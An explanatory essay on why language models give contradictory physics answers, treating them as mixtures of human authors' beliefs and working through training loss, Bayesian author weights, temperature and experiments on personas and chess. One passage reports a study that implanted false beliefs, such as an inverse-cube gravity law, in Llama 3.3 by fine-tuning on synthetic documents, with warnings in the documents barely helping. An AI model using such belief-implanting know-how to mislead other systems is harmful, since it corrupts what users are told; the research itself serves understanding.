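# Inconsistent physics answers from language models as a mixture of human beliefs in the training text

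## Two explanations for inconsistent physics answers

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and assistants such as ChatGPT use one to answer questions. Language models sometimes give contradictory answers to physics questions that have the same solution. Suppose a model is asked what horizontal force keeps a puck gliding across frictionless ice at constant speed, and whether the cable of a lift rising at constant speed pulls harder than gravity, less hard, or equally hard. Newton's first law answers both questions. No net force acts on an object moving at constant velocity, so nothing pushes the puck along, and the cable's pull equals the lift's weight. The model might get the puck right but then answer that the cable must pull harder than gravity because the lift is going up. That answer relies on the idea that motion needs a force,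 which would have given the wrong answer about the puck.

The two questions are equivalent, meaning that an expert would answer both from the same physical principle. The idea that motion needs a force is a misconception, a false idea about physics that many people share and apply to many questions. *Dominant misconceptions and alluvial flows between Engineering and Physical Science students* (2024) lists it as "Motion implies active force" in a catalogue of the ideas behind answers to the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used multiple-choice test of mechanics. The wrong options on such a test are called distractors, and test writers often match them to misconceptions. The lift example comes from research on students that Bao and Redish describe in *Model Analysis*. Engineering students at the University of Maryland answered one question about a metal sphere on a platform moving down at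 constant velocity and another about a lift going up on a cable. More students got the sphere question right, and the common mistake on the lift question was to say that the cable pulls harder than gravity.

For language models, the puck and the lift are only illustrations, and current assistants would probably get both right. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three assistants from late 2025 a mechanics test that was not yet public, and all three answered most of it correctly. Contradictions were easier to find in early 2023. In *ChatGPT and the frustrated Socrates*, Gregorcic and Pendrill (2023) asked ChatGPT for the acceleration of a thrown teddy bear at its highest point, which is the ordinary downward acceleration of gravity even though the bear is momentarily at rest. The answers were "often full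 of contradictions", and leading questions did little to resolve them.

One explanation for such a contradiction is that the language model has no usable world model, that is, no internal representation of how things behave that it can use to answer many different questions. On this view, it gets the puck right because textbooks mention pucks, ice and Newton's first law together so often that it can predict the right words from the wording of the question, and nothing links that success to its answer about the lift. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes two influential versions of this view. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model stitches together word sequences "without any reference to meaning". Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts sequences and so, properly speaking, has no notion of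 truth or falsehood.

The other reading is that the language model reproduces the beliefs of people who disagree. Physicists wrote some of its training text, and people who think that motion needs a force wrote some of the rest. An author here is whoever produced a given document. Each author answers many questions from one belief system, a set of connected claims that may be true or false. A language model that imitates all the authors learns a mixture, which is a weighted average of their probability distributions. On this reading, the textbook wording of the puck question led the model to give a physicist's answer, and the everyday lift question led it to give somebody else's.

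Both readings predict contradictions, so finding one more contradiction does not help to choose between them.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xᵢ₋₁, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model's context is the text it has available when it answers. A new conversation has a new context, so yesterday's correct answer about the puck does not affect today's answer about the lift.

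Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT*, show how much context matters. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, two openings: "In physics, force is" and "In law, force is". After the first, "interaction" was far more probable than any other noun, and the model continued with a sound textbook definition. After the second, "power" led by a smaller margin, and the model went on to write about coercion. The same network thus gave two definitions of force without mixing them.

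Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most probable token. Near zero, the program always picks that token, so the same context gives the same answer every time. At higher settings, it sometimes picks less probable tokens. In the same example, the legal definition would then vary more between attempts than the physical one, because its most probable token had only a small lead. Two answers may therefore contradict each other because their contexts differed or because the program picks tokens at random.

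Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the network learns only to predict text, and the result is a base model. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, because a question in a document is often followed by something other than its answer. Developers then apply post-training, which rewards helpful and accurate answers and turns the base model into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the two stages in terms close to the mixture reading. In their account, pre-training teaches the language model to simulate many personas, which are types of speaker whose style and beliefs it imitates, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, and they credit Jacob Andreas, among others.

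### The mixture reading before and after Andreas

A rough version of this explanation was circulating by August 2020. In *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, skybrian (2020) argued that asking what GPT-3 believes is like asking what a library believes, since a library can hold two books that contradict each other. If two equally popular versions of the poem "Jabberwocky" differed at some line, GPT-3 would presumably pick one at random. If school science texts and flat-earth rants were written in different styles, GPT-3 would seem to believe in a round or flat earth depending on the style of the text it was completing. The post contained no experiment, and one commenter reasonably replied that the claim was testable and that nobody should hold strong views before testing it.

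Andreas (2022) gave the first clear statement of the mixture reading in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Suppose a text begins "the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, and the training text will contain little about it. To continue plausibly, a language model has to predict what else a person who believed it would probably believe. Andreas therefore argues that training on documents by many individuals rewards a language model for working out from the context what sort of author is writing, and for keeping to that author's beliefs.

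In a footnote, Andreas objects to earlier attempts to measure and repair the beliefs of a language model as a whole. If the people who wrote the training text held incompatible beliefs, he argues, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition: "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". In the lift example, the question "what does the language model believe about the cable?" therefore has no answer. We can only ask what the model predicts for the author suggested by the particular context.

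He illustrates the point with prompts in which a person named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf at the same moment in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 had Pat correctly predict that the two would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first. Without being asked, GPT-3 then added that this prediction was incorrect and explained that both fall at the same rate without air resistance.

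Andreas always took the most probable token, so chance played no part, and only the description of Pat differed between the prompts. The unasked correction is more telling because it attributes the misconception to Pat and the right physics to the narrator within one passage. Still, these are two samples that Andreas chose as illustrations. The vacuum drop is a common classroom demonstration (usually with a feather), and accounts of it often include a newcomer who guesses wrong. The prompt also stated who was predicting, which someone who asks an assistant about a lift does not do.

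A later result gives some reason to doubt the footnote. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a language model acts as if it held one belief per question. They used cases about whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they made 16 different requests, including probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single supposed degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put the remaining answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

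So in these fields, the best recent systems behave as though something in them held a belief. That does not refute Andreas's footnote, which is about what to expect from training on text by people who disagree. Post-training may since have led the models to answer as one speaker, and the 16 requests varied the decision to be made but not the speaker. Still, we cannot assume the footnote applies to a current assistant without checking.

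### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The language model is imitating people who disagree" can mean three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

Calling the answers a mixture of human beliefs can mean that the training text contains conflicting beliefs. This is almost certainly true, though people can write false sentences without believing them. In *Exploring pedagogical content knowledge of physics teaching assistants* (2026), a teaching assistant considers a box pulled along the floor at constant speed and writes that some students might think the pull is greater than the friction. The teaching assistant knows this is wrong, but a language model that did not reliably track who holds which view could learn the misconception from what physics teachers write.

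It can also mean that the language model represents these beliefs as belonging to different authors. This is a much stronger claim than skybrian's comparison to a library, which holds both books but doesn't represent either author's beliefs. Andreas argues that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs and goals of whoever produced the context, and that these representations then influence the text the model produces next. He limits the claim to some contexts and writes that current language models only approximate this description. His best-controlled evidence comes from a small network he trained on an invented encyclopedia whose authors disagree.

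Evidence from larger language models is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave language models the roles of historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to see whether the network marked a statement as true. Prompting for a role changed the answers but barely changed the internal marking. This fits the idea that a language model keeps a character's claims separate from other information. It fits less well with the idea that beliefs exist only for the characters, since the marking stayed much the same from role to role. But probes can fail. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed even on simple negations of the sentences they were trained on, and warned that a probe may pick up what people commonly believe instead of what is true.

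Finally, it can mean that disagreement among authors caused a particular contradiction. This claim matters for the puck and the lift, but nothing so far establishes it. To support it, someone would have to hold the physics fixed, change only the cues about who is writing, and find that the answer about the lift changes with them. Even then, other contradictions would need other explanations. In the example that opens Andreas's paper, GPT-3 continued a sentence about never having eaten grilled cheese before a mother's death by adding that the mother always made it for the narrator in childhood. No author with a consistent set of beliefs would write that, and Andreas treats it as a failure to model an author. Marks and colleagues likewise attribute some self-contradictions to the language model's limited abilities.

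### Whether a mixture contains a world model

If the mixture reading is right, a contradiction is weaker evidence that a language model lacks a world model, though it is still no evidence that the model has one. The part of the mixture that imitates physicists might work out what forces do, or it might be a large stock of sentences that physicists often write. The two readings can also both be true. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, another forum post, argues that language models contain many implicit models of the world, tied to the different characters they imitate, and that these add up to "a bunch of fragments".

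Levinstein and Herrmann explain that the fact that language models only predict text doesn't settle whether they keep track of what is true. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict the next word. But it may not be, since some tasks reward accurate beliefs and others do not, so they conclude that the question is largely empirical.

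In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested whether three leading language models of 2026 could reason in worlds where motion does need a force. One world obeyed the invented law F = mv, in which force sets velocity instead of acceleration; another followed Aristotle's mechanics. Each language model had to induce the rules from everyday descriptions, state them in usable form and predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 runs in each world. This is a respectable score, because the language models had to reason from observations without an Aristotelian to imitate, and failing any stage meant failing the run. But it is well below what one would expect if the misconception that motion needs a force were available to them as a complete belief system that they could apply to any new question.

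## How training on many authors builds a mixture of beliefs

The mixture reading depends on the claim that a network trained to predict text by people who disagree should give some probability to each of their answers, roughly in proportion to how often each answer appears. This follows from how pre-training scores predictions.

A program shows the network a piece of real text and looks up the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The network's penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

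Suppose the same sentence about a lift rising at constant speed appears many times in the training text. In 59 percent of cases it goes on to say that the cable's pull "equals" the lift's weight, and in 41 percent that it "exceeds" the weight. A network that gave "equals" a probability of 0.99, because that is the right answer, would have an average loss of 1.89 (using natural logarithms). A network that gave it 0.59 would have an average loss of 0.68, the lowest possible. The confident network has a very low loss on the documents that get the physics right, but its loss on the others is high enough to make its average worse. The loss depends only on what people wrote, so truth affects it only if true answers are more common, or easier to predict, than false ones.

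### The mixture formula

Now suppose these documents come from different authors. Write w(a) for the share of the training text that author a wrote, and p(x | a) for the probability that this author would write the text x. The probability of x across the whole body of text is then

p(x) = Σ w(a) p(x | a)

where Σ means adding up over all the authors. This is the mixture, and a network with the lowest possible average loss would assign exactly these probabilities.

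The weights change as a text goes on, because the earlier part is evidence about who is writing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Multiply each author's weight by the probability that this author would have written the text so far, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

w(a | text so far) = w(a) p(text so far | a) / p(text so far)

The ideal predictor averages the authors' predictions for the next token using these updated weights. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) derives the same kind of predictor for a network trained on artificial languages. A program generates a new, unlabelled language for every training sequence, so the network has to infer the language from the tokens so far to predict well. As a sequence gets longer, the weight concentrates on the language that produced it.

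The formula specifies only the network's output probabilities. A network could produce them without representing authors, for instance by storing a separate frequency for every question in its training text. The two kinds of network would give different probabilities when an earlier answer in the context helps predict a later one.

### The puck and the lift in numbers

As an invented example, suppose Newtonian authors have a weight of 0.6 and authors who think motion needs a force have a weight of 0.4. Each author gives the answer that fits their own view with probability 0.95 and the opposite answer with probability 0.05. For now, the wording of the questions gives no hint about who is writing.

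When asked either question in a new context, the ideal predictor gives the Newtonian answer with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. If the two answers are sampled from these probabilities in separate contexts, they are independent, so they conflict with probability 2 × 0.59 × 0.41, or about 48 percent of the time. That is almost as often as two coin tosses differ, even though every author in the training text is fairly consistent.

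In a single context, both answers come from the same imagined author. They conflict only if that author slips on exactly one of them, which has probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. After one Newtonian answer, the weight of the Newtonian authors rises from 0.6 to 0.57 / 0.59 = 0.966, and the probability that the next answer is Newtonian rises from 0.59 to 0.92. After one answer based on the misconception, the predictor would repeat the misconception with probability 0.88.

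If a network stored a separate frequency for each question and ignored its earlier answer, it would give conflicting answers 48 percent of the time in both settings. The drop from 48 to 9.5 percent therefore suggests that the network links the two questions through something like an author, although it might instead just copy the pattern of its last answer.

Wording can make the contradictions more frequent. Suppose Newtonian authors are nine times as likely as the others to write about a puck on frictionless ice, and the others are three times as likely as Newtonian authors to describe a lift in everyday language. The puck question then raises the Newtonian weight to 0.93, while the lift question lowers it to 0.33. The probability of the right answer is 0.89 for the puck and 0.35 for the lift. The two answers conflict 62 percent of the time, nearly always because the puck answer is right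 and the lift answer is wrong.

### What the weights measure

The weights depend on how much text expresses each belief, not on how many people hold it. A physicist who writes a 200,000-word textbook counts for as much as 400 people who each write a 500-word forum post. A survey that finds a misconception in most of the population is therefore a poor guide to its weight in a language model. Most people who would get the lift question wrong have never written about lift cables, while physics teachers write about them as part of their job. For questions that physicists find too dull to discuss, most of the text may come from people who get them wrong.

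The formula is harder to apply to forum threads, because several people write in the same document. Marks and colleagues point out that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating its participants. In such a thread, a wrong post about the lift may raise the probability of a correction rather than of another wrong post. The figure of 9.5 percent assumes one author per context, but much of the text on the web has several.

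Textbooks also quote misconceptions to correct them, but this would not lead the ideal predictor to repeat them as fact. A physicist's p(x | a) includes sentences like "many students think that the cable pulls harder", and the ideal predictor would give the false claim a high probability only after an opening like "many students think that".

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, provide some evidence that an actual network does not separate a claim from its setting so neatly. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on up to 40,000 machine-written documents supporting a false claim. In some runs, they put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and would make language models believe something false. In others, they also listed which parts were false. These warnings weakened belief in the most blatantly false claims but had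 little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The model had not failed to understand the warnings, since it easily spotted them when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had no strong effect on belief either.

These documents argued for the false claim at length, whereas a textbook that mentions a false claim usually gives the right answer a line or two later, so textbooks probably have a weaker effect.

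One of the false claims was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. After training, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The model thus contradicted itself about physics after training on two bodies of text known to disagree. However, the researchers added the false documents after ordinary training, so the experiment did not test how a network handles conflicting text it is trained on at the same time, which is the case the mixture reading describes.

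### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tested the idea on simple text whose authors he knew. He imagined an encyclopedia covering a small set of statements, such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The three types contribute equally, and each article lists statements that its single author believes.

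He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and used them to train an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary of them. Nothing in the articles identified the author.

The trained network produced articles that contradicted each other, as the original encyclopedia did, but most articles kept to one point of view. Of all the articles it produced, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author, and 36 percent only with an O-type author. The ideal predictor would produce about a third of each. If the network had switched author types partway through an article, the article would have mixed A and B statements and counted as O-type, so the 36 percent share allows for only a few such articles.

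Andreas next trained a simple classifier to predict the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, and it was right for 98 percent of new articles. That is probably close to the best possible accuracy. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, an O-type author will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16. Nothing in those statements would distinguish that author from an A-type or B-type one, so even a perfect classifier would be right about 98 percent of the time.

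Finally, he set the network's starting state to its average state for A-type articles. It then generated A-type statements 89 percent of the time and O-type text the rest. This matters more than the classifier's success because it shows that changing the internal state changes the output, whereas a classifier can detect information that has no effect on what the network writes.

The experiment shows that prediction alone can lead a network to represent authors, even though nobody labels them. It does not measure how well this works on web text. Andreas acknowledges that people write to achieve goals and do not list random facts. A network can also infer a belief from a context only if something in the context correlates with that belief. Every statement in an A-type article is a clue to its author's beliefs, whereas a person's view of lift cables may leave hardly any trace in the rest of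 what that person writes.

Andreas discusses an experiment with real text in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM in 2017 on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy. Setting that unit to a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Reviewers reveal their opinion in almost every sentence, so this is close to the best case for inferring an author's attitude.

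### Whether authors who are right form a group

A language model is trained on too many authors to learn each one separately, and no author is right about everything. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that it learns groups of authors instead. Authors who tend to be right may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model could use these features to infer a "truthful persona" from the context and predict true statements, even on a topic where its training text had nothing by that author.

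They tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant far weaker than those of 2026, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular falsehoods. First they trained classifiers on Alpaca's internal activity as it processed a question, before it began to answer. The best classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65 percent, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. This was better than guessing, but not by enough to suggest a sharp division between truthful and untruthful speakers.

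They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. According to an automatic grader, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. Human graders were stricter but found the same pattern, with a rise from 32 to 58 percent after training on truthful answers and a fall to 7 percent after training on false ones. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so the gain did not come from general practice at answering questions.

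Joshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra training switched Alpaca towards a persona it already had. They mention another explanation in a footnote. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and the right answer is often "no", so Alpaca may have partly learned to reject assumptions. Their check on a different collection of misconceptions does not rule this out, because training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent.

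In a more controlled, artificial experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on equations by several simulated authors. Each of the four operators had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Some authors usually used the true meanings of all the operators. The researchers then introduced new authors whose equations covered only three operators, and looked at what the network predicted for them on the fourth.

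When the training text contained a consistently truthful group, the network predicted that a new truthful author would also be right about the fourth operator. In another version, each of the original authors was right about a different pair of operators. The network then predicted false answers even for the most truthful new author, because the original author most similar to that author was wrong about the fourth operator.

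The network also appeared to compute both answers before giving one. Classifiers could recover the true answer from its internal state with 92 to 100 percent accuracy and the false answer with 79 to 96 percent, whichever kind of author it was imitating. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation much less often. A language model that gets the lift question wrong may still have the right answer available internally, though a result from a four-layer network doing arithmetic is weak evidence for this.

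"True" in this experiment only meant the set of answers that one group of authors shared. A group that shared the same false beliefs would have worked just as well. In physics, a truthful persona should therefore help most where people who are right about one question are also right about the others. The Maryland students in Bao and Redish's research often got the metal sphere question right and the lift question wrong, so one of a person's answers may not predict the next very well.

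Some later work supports parts of the idea in larger language models. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model statements by one of three personas. The weight on that persona in the model's internal state rose from one third to 0.95 as the number of statements grew to 128. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that a formula based on Bayes' rule closely predicted such shifts. But these personas differed in personality and values, not in how often they were right.

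Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend that a false claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model did not believe the claim. They suggest that training changed a part of the network that handles role-play without changing the model's ordinary beliefs. When they trained on documents instead, a similar instruction did not reliably keep the model from believing the claim. Language models can evidently learn a false claim as part of a role, but they don't always do so.

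### Whether training removes false beliefs

Language models are often more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one, even when their training text contains many wrong answers, so matching the frequencies in that text cannot fully explain what they do. Perhaps right answers are easier to predict because they follow from a few rules, while people make many different mistakes.

Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using mathematics problems such as factoring, solving equations and differentiation. His main training text contained 5,000 problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b +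 c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac.

A network can give the right answer a much higher probability than any single wrong answer without preferring the truth, which makes such a preference hard to measure. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, the average in the main test, and a network has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 among the wrong answers, so each gets about 0.04.

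Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong answer that his program could have produced, and calculated

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong))

Each problem appeared twice in the main training text, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A network that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct answer a share of exactly 50 percent, however it divided the rest among other answers. A share above 50 percent therefore shows a preference for the correct answer. A lower share is harder to interpret, because the network may just not have learned the mathematics.

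In a network with 86 million parameters, the right answer had a share of 59.0 percent against random errors. Comparing it only with the wrong answer in the training text would have given 77.6 percent, making the margin above 50 percent look about three times as large. Against one coherent false rule, the share was only 48.8 percent. It fell slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3 percent.

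So training modestly favoured the truth over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule. Networks below 86 million parameters showed no preference even against random errors on this training text, although some did on another. The same pattern appeared in larger networks of a different design, with up to 3.08 billion parameters. On new problems, they favoured the truth in 54.5 to 56.8 percent of cases against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent against a consistent false rule. These networks are small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones.

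The difference also affected the networks' answers. On 500 test problems, the 86-million-parameter networks trained with random errors got 53 percent right, compared with 36 percent for those trained with a coherent false rule.

The deciding factor seems to be whether the network can predict the error from the problem. Krestnikov tested this by keeping the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changing the rule for choosing among them in the training text. In the most predictable version, a single digit in the problem determined how far the wrong answer was from the right one, so a network could learn the rule as a table of ten entries. The results below are for networks with 474 million parameters.

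| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From one digit in the problem | 43.4% |
| From the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| From the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, a pattern the networks never learned | 54.8% |

When the networks could learn the pattern of errors, the right answer lost its advantage. It still had a share of 65 percent when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern picked out, so the figure of 43.4 percent does not mean that the networks came to prefer the false system. The low figure may partly reflect less confidence in the right answer, but the data that Krestnikov saved cannot show whether it does.

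Training a network to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text, so he had hoped to show more generally that a false system is easier to filter out when it takes more information to describe. Two of his experiments appeared to support this, but he no longer counts either as evidence for it.

One of them used several false rules, picking one at random for each problem. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the proportion of problems on which the network gave the right answer a higher probability than a given wrong one rose from 47 to 79 percent. But the right answer's share of the probability, compared with all the wrong answers together, stayed at 48 percent. The two wrong answers were splitting the probability that one had held before, so the right answer was more likely to exceed each of them.

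The other experiment used a single false rule that relied on a list of stored numbers. As the list grew from 1 number to 64, the right answer's share against the wrong answer in the training text rose from 56 to 72 percent in the largest network. Its share against all the wrong answers the rule could have produced fell from 56 to 51 percent. A network that had not memorised the list spread its guesses across it, which looked like a preference for the truth when the right answer was compared with only one wrong answer.

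That experiment also produced an exception, which suggests that coherence is not always enough for a false rule to prevail over the right answer. With only one number on the list, the false rule always made the first multiplication wrong by the same amount, which is as coherent as an error can be, yet the right answer still had a share of 56 percent. This may be partly because the later steps of these solutions were correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

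Common misconceptions in physics should survive training in much the same way as Krestnikov's coherent false rules, though this is an inference, since he did not train on physics. The idea that motion needs a force is a single rule that applies to many questions, and it makes wrong answers predictable. It implies that the cable of a lift moving at constant speed pulls harder than gravity on the way up and less hard than gravity on the way down. A student's slip with a calculator is much more like a random error, so training would discourage it somewhat but do little to discourage the misconception. The probability a model gives the misconception would then depend largely on how often it appears in the training text. In Krestnikov's smallest networks, a coherent false rule that produced 60 percent of the solutions beat the right answer in 72 percent of comparisons, and one that produced 80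 percent beat it in 90 percent.

A network may learn a false rule less readily from physics text than from the mathematics problems, because people apply their misconceptions less regularly than a program does. Physics text also contains measurements, worked solutions and explicit corrections, all of which are easier to predict with Newton's laws, whereas nothing else in the mathematics problems counted against the false rule. These differences should help a network learn Newton's laws, but they don't train it to forget the misconception, because losing that idea would make it worse at predicting the training text written by people who think that motion needs a force.

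## How a mixture becomes a single answer

After pre-training, a network may give the right answer about the lift a probability of 0.59 and the misconception a probability of 0.41. Someone who asks about the lift sees only one answer, and the temperature setting affects which one. To apply a temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

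p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

Here y is one possible next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens z. At a temperature of 1, the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each belief appears about as often as the authors' weights imply. Lower temperatures widen any gap between the probabilities.

| Temperature | Right answer about the lift | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
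| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

At a sampling temperature near zero, the result resembles an election in which each author's votes are proportional to how much they wrote. The losing belief never appears in an answer, although the network still gives it a probability of 0.41.

Lowering the temperature can either remove a contradiction or make it appear every time. When the wording gives no hint about the author, the answers to the puck and lift questions conflict 48 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 but never near zero, because the right answer is the most likely one for both questions. When the wording favours different authors for the two questions, the conflict rate rises from 62 percent at a temperature of 1 to 100 percent near zero, because the right answer is the most likely one only for the puck question.

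The network averages the authors' probabilities, whereas an election counts their favourite answers, so the comparison between the two is not exact. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, illustrate the difference with two authors who usually get a problem wrong, each in a different way. If each gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a different wrong answer 0.6, the right answer averages 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.3 each. The right answer then has the highest average probability, even though it is neither author's favourite.

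The program also chooses between tokens, and different tokens can express the same belief. If half the physicists write that the cable's pull "equals" the weight and half write that it "balances" the weight, each word gets a probability of about 0.295. The program then picks "exceeds", which has a probability of 0.41, although the two words for the right answer total about 0.59. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem because each option has a single letter.

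### When low temperature beats every author

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that only imitates people can outperform all of them, which they call transcendence. They assume k authors who are equally likely to answer any question. If author i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x), the mixture that an ideal network learns is a plain average:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

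Now give each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write R for the average reward over a test. When the program samples at a temperature of 1, the network's reward is the average of the authors' rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so plain sampling can at best equal the best author.

The proof does not cover low temperatures, because always picking the most probable answer is not a form of averaging. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this policy earns more than the best author, then so does every temperature below some threshold, and that the reverse also holds. (Their formula for temperature differs from the one above at moderate settings, but both pick the most probable answer near zero.)

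Newtonian authors answer the lift question correctly 95 percent of the time. The low-temperature network answers it correctly every time, because it doesn't reproduce their occasional slips. This depends on the right answer being the most probable one. If the two groups of authors swapped weights, the right answer's probability would fall to 0.41 and the network would get the question wrong every time.

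Zhang and colleagues describe two situations that meet the condition. In one, a single author knows the right answers but sometimes picks an answer at random. In the other, each author is an expert in one area and guesses elsewhere. With three such authors and a four-option test divided equally among their areas, the expert on each question gives the right answer a probability of 1 and the other two give it 1/4. The right answer therefore averages 1/2, while each wrong answer averages 1/6. Each author scores 50 percent on the whole test, but the low-temperature network scores 100 percent. Both situations rely on errors being random, so that they don't concentrate on one wrong answer.

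### Chess players and their blunders

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on game records from the chess site Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks predicted each record character by character, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength levels.

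At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player whose games they had learned from. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third network did not outperform the players it had learned from.

The researchers analyzed 100 games by the first network to see where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the simple idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and then blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the sound move can still be the most common one.

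Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because the players in its training games were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does. Moves did vary least in the third set of games, at least in positions that occurred often enough to compare. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three sets of games and excludes most middle-game positions, which are usually unique.

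They also found that lower temperatures improved the scores of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. This is weaker evidence for voting among authors, because the passage contains the answer and nobody knows which authors' errors the lower temperature removed.

### Errors that authors share

A follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used simulated authors whose mistakes could be controlled. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, gave each author a mixture of true and false facts about it, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these authors. With 100 authors who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly near zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single author.

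For most facts, a majority of the authors were wrong, but their errors were independent, so the true answer was usually still the most common. Suppose that 40 percent of authors know the right answer to a physics question and 45 percent share one misconception. The misconception is then the most common answer, and lowering the temperature to zero raises its share of the model's answers from 45 to 100 percent. One would expect this with the lift question, where most people who go wrong give the same wrong answer.

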